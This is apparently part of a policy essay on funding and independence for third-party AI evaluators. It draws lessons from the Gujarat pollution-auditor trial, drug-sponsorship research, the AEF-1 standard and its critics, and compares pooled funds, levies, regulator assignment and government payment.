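Venture-backed companies can get into trouble while they are growing. The company in the first section's example earned $4 million a year, spent $10 million and had $18 million from investors, enough to last three years. If it tried to grow faster by spending $16 million a year before its revenue increased, the same money would last 18 months. Its investors might then refuse to invest more unless it dropped its least profitable work. The company could survive by giving up evaluations altogether, which would benefit its shareholders but leave everyone who relied on the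 tests without them.

Combining these sources protects an evaluator only if they don't fail together. Suppose both foundations in the invented example got their money from shares in Anthropic. A fall in the share price could reduce both grants, so it would be safer to treat them as one source with a 75% share. The evaluator's concentration would then be 0.585 instead of 0.335. If its developer contract was also with Anthropic, counting that as part of the same source would raise the concentration to 0.735.

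A general slump in the AI industry would be worse still. Donors who own AI shares would have less to give, developers might cut their testing budgets, and venture investors would become more cautious. The government contract would probably be the least affected of the five sources in the example, but it pays for only about five weeks of the evaluator's work each year.

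## Which funding arrangements best protect independence?

A secure income doesn't make an evaluator independent if the company it tests can still choose, pay and replace it. The best experiment on changing that arrangement was a two-year trial among textile factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

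### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Many of these plants hire and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules required auditors to hold a certificate, which they could lose for filing false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, usually less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

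The researchers chose about half of 473 plants at random for a new system that made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
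- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

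The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most, probably because they expected the regulator to see more accurate reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. This is a good reason to look at how an AI evaluator gets its work, even if its staff are clearly honest.

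Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee with a bribe. Back-checks would do less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

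### Would it work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. An auditor and a back-checker in Gujarat can measure the same factory chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent AI evaluators might disagree about whether a model was scheming, and no law sets a limit for scheming.

Back-checks would be easier for software tests, because a second evaluator could rerun the first one's tasks on the same version of the model. In the software budget above, model use and staff time for one test come to $56,800, so repeating one test in five would add an average of $11,360 per test, or about 9%. The first evaluator would have to share its private tasks, and the developer would have to keep that version of the model available.

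AI also has far fewer companies to test and far fewer evaluators to test them. The Gujarat trial included hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, while only a handful of developers build frontier models and perhaps two or three evaluators can test them well for any one danger. Even with random assignment, an evaluator would expect to be assigned to the same developer again soon.

The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the trial it had the water or electricity cut off at about one in ten of those studied. A more honest report on an AI model might have much less effect if no official had to act on it.

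The 80% improvement is therefore a poor forecast for AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything like that. But Gujarat's old system already had certificates and compulsory rotation, which should worry people who expect those measures to be enough. They might work better elsewhere, because Gujarat's regulator enforced its rules on auditors weakly. Still, the federal FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among licensed evaluators, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

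### Evidence from drug trials

AI evaluators are more likely to have the subtler kind of bias found in medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for the health research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

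The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. A manufacturer can design a sound trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the difference may not reflect bias, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products that already look promising. Sponsors weren't assigned at random, so the review is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat trial.

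An AI developer could get a similar advantage by commissioning only the tests it expects its model to pass, even if the evaluator had complete editorial control and reported every result accurately. A back-check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the repeated test would give the same result. To prevent this bias, someone other than the developer has to choose at least some of the tests.

The amount of money at stake seems to matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose. An AI evaluator that also hopes to sell monitoring software to a developer likewise has more to lose.

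### What do evaluators' own rules require?

In its letter of 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum tried to rule out the most serious conflicts of interest. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and SaferAI. They want developers to choose embedded evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company they assess, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. They also want evaluators to disclose and reduce any other conflicts. These conditions don't rule out an ordinary fee.

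The letter also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for "funding mechanisms" that would let evaluators trust they would still have money after an unflattering report. The funding proposal goes further than banning payment by results, because it covers the next contract as well as the present one. But the letter doesn't explain who would provide the money.

The Forum's standard, AEF-1, applies to third-party evaluations more generally. It bars the tested company from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The Forum says METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users. METR (2025) told its donors that its staff had contributed to the standard. Evaluators know better than most people how a developer might interfere with a test, but their involvement also means they helped decide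 what they would have to disclose about themselves.

Evaluators' policies differ, especially on fees. METR takes no money from AI companies, while Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. Apollo's fee policy makes it more likely that OpenAI is paying for Apollo's embedded pilot, though neither has announced a fee.

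Under its policy, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less, which can catch conflicts of interest that nobody thought to list. But METR has to guess how an outsider would react, and people tend to judge their own colleagues generously. Publishing the conflicts would let outsiders decide for themselves.

### Gaps in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first article on evaluators' funding, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He responded on 3 December with a list of loopholes. He complains that the standard is about 19 pages long but doesn't engage with the long literature on conflicts of interest, whereas the equivalent policy for medical journals takes about a page.

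His most convincing criticism is that the AEF-1 checklist's employment question covers only current jobs. It asks whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left OpenAI last month could truthfully answer no, and so could someone with a job offer from the company. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

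Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list his previous job. A co-author of Transluce's report on AI and mental health had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, one of the models Transluce assessed.

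None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR did tell its readers about the job talks. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, a general duty broad enough to cover a job offer or a recent employer. The gap is mainly in the checklist, where the question is so narrow that an evaluator can give a reassuring answer despite such a conflict.

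The checklist could fix this by asking whether anyone on the evaluation had worked for the company or a competitor, taken its money or discussed a job with it in the past four years. Disclosing such ties would be easy. Excluding everyone who had them would be much harder, because so many people with the right skills have worked for a developer. A sensible compromise would be to exclude people who are discussing a job with the company and disclose older ties.

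Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor is also reasonable. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the experts who write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could similarly let a researcher with a conflict of interest explain technical details but not write the conclusions.

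Conflicts of interest involving family or donors are harder to uncover. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from their father's charity to assess the company, and considers a job there. He argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. A question about close relatives would be easy to add, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own. It could ask donors who provide more than, say, 5% of its income to disclose large holdings in AI companies. Some would refuse, and the evaluator would have to decide whether it could manage without their money.

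Bak-Coleman recognises that better disclosure can't remove the hope of future access. Officials could at least make disclosure compulsory. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, so firmer European rules are possible.

### Who should pay, and who should choose?

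The table compares five arrangements, some of which can be combined. For instance, a law could raise money through a levy and have a regulator assign the evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the relationship | Main pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income cap set by the evaluator | Developers up to the cap, others for the rest | The developer | Either side | Wanting to be invited back |
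| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | The fund | The fund, though developers can stop contributing or refuse access | Keeping contributors happy |
| Compulsory levy | Developers | Whoever the law names | Whoever the law names | Lobbying to reduce the levy or control the spending |
| Assignment by a regulator | Developers or taxpayers | The regulator, preferably by a random draw | The regulator | Pleasing the regulator |
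| Government as sole payer | Taxpayers | The government | The government | Budgets and politics |

A cap on income from developers, like FAR.AI's, is the easiest arrangement to introduce because the evaluator can adopt it alone. It limits how much damage a developer can do by withdrawing its fees. But the developer still chooses the evaluator and controls access, so even an evaluator that takes no fees from developers could be passed over or lose access.

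METR has published strong criticism under such a policy. In May 2026, it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, framing and questions made it weak evidence about the overall risk. It is encouraging that METR published this about a company that gives it free model use, but we can't tell from this case what METR would have written if Anthropic had paid it a fee.

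### A pooled fund or a levy?

With a pooled fund, AI companies would not pay their assessors directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which it estimates would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those working with a single company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

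Five companies paying the lowest estimate would provide $50 million a year, about six times what METR spent in 2024. They would have to give much more than they gave to their existing AI Safety Fund. It would also be fairer to base the charge on total computing spending than on capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has far less capital spending than one that builds data centres, even if both train equally powerful models.

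A pooled fund's main weakness is that contributors can leave. In this example, each of five companies provides a fifth of the money, so one withdrawal would hurt more than it would in a fund with many contributors. The fund's managers might therefore avoid assessors known for embarrassing contributors, even if nobody asked them to. The fund could reduce this risk by collecting several years' contributions in advance and keeping company representatives out of the choice of assessors. The proposal is sensible even though Tlaie works at SaferAI, which could benefit from such a fund.

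With a levy, developers couldn't threaten to withhold their contributions. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded AI evaluators is based on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A plant's owner helps pay for the inspector but can't choose a different one.

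An AI levy would give developers a new reason to lobby. They might push for a lower rate, or for the money to go to harmless research instead of tests. Income from a levy on spending would also fall in a slump, just when developers might be cutting their safety staff. The body that collected the levy would need reserves of a year or more to keep testing steady. It would also need a fair way of choosing evaluators, because a law could make payment compulsory and still let each developer pick its own evaluator.

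### Assigning evaluators

Having a regulator assign auditors comes closest to the new system in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would help finance the system through an opt-in fee. Making it opt-in is a serious weakness, because a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. In Gujarat, plants in the trial had to use the auditor they were given.

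Assignment protects independence by reducing what an evaluator can lose by writing a harsh report. In the earlier example, a harsh report had an expected cost of $45,000 because the developer might not renew the contract. If a random draw decided who got the next contract, a harsh report wouldn't change the evaluator's chance of winning it, so the expected cost would be zero. An assigned evaluator with a legal right of access also wouldn't need to worry about being invited back.

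A draw should include only evaluators qualified to test for the danger in question. A virology group, for example, should not be assigned to look for scheming. Developers would also need a right to object, for example to an evaluator that a competitor partly owned. But if a developer could reject two out of three qualified groups, it would effectively be choosing its own evaluator again. The regulator could require a specific reason for each objection and publish it.

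The Federation also worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. An official who could pick evaluators freely might assign a lenient one to a company the president liked. Choosing evaluators by public random draw would make that harder, and so would back-checks by a group the official didn't choose.

Paying for accuracy would need some care, because the Forum's letter opposes any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. Gujarat's second-year bonus depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, not on whether the readings were favourable. A rule for AI could therefore allow such bonuses while still forbidding payment for a favourable result. They would suit tests with a clear score, but in open-ended investigations evaluators might learn to write what they expected the next group to write.

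### Should governments pay for everything?

If governments paid for all testing, developers would have no financial hold over evaluators. Some tests also need classified information, especially about weapons, and a government can run these more easily than a charity can. Thurnherr and colleagues describe earlier research on auditing in nine industries, which found that public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive. But they warn that too much public involvement can make testing less efficient, and that tests developed entirely inside government do little to build a wider field of evaluators.

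If evaluators had only one payer, however, a single budget cut could close several of them at once. A government that hoped its country would lead in AI might not want to hear that its most successful developer had built something dangerous, and there would be no other customer to pay for a second opinion.

The best combination would probably be a compulsory levy, random assignment among qualified evaluators, a flat fee that covers the work, and back-checks on a sample of the results. The law would also have to guarantee evaluators access to unreleased models. Donors should still fund some groups directly, because a regulator could overlook a danger or choose poor tests, and someone outside the system needs the money to point out such mistakes.

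### A trial that developers could run now

Developers could test part of this arrangement without waiting for a law. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could each agree on three acceptable evaluators for cyber tests and put the money for a year's tests into an account run by a neutral body. A random draw would choose the evaluator for half of the releases, and the developer would choose for the rest, as it does now. Another group would repeat some tests from both halves without knowing which evaluators the developers had picked.

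If three developers each released four models, the trial would produce only 12 evaluations in its first year, six in each half. It could detect a problem as large as Gujarat's but would probably miss a modest bias. It would still show how practical assignment is, including how often developers object to an evaluator, how much a back-check costs, and whether two groups can get the same result from the same model.
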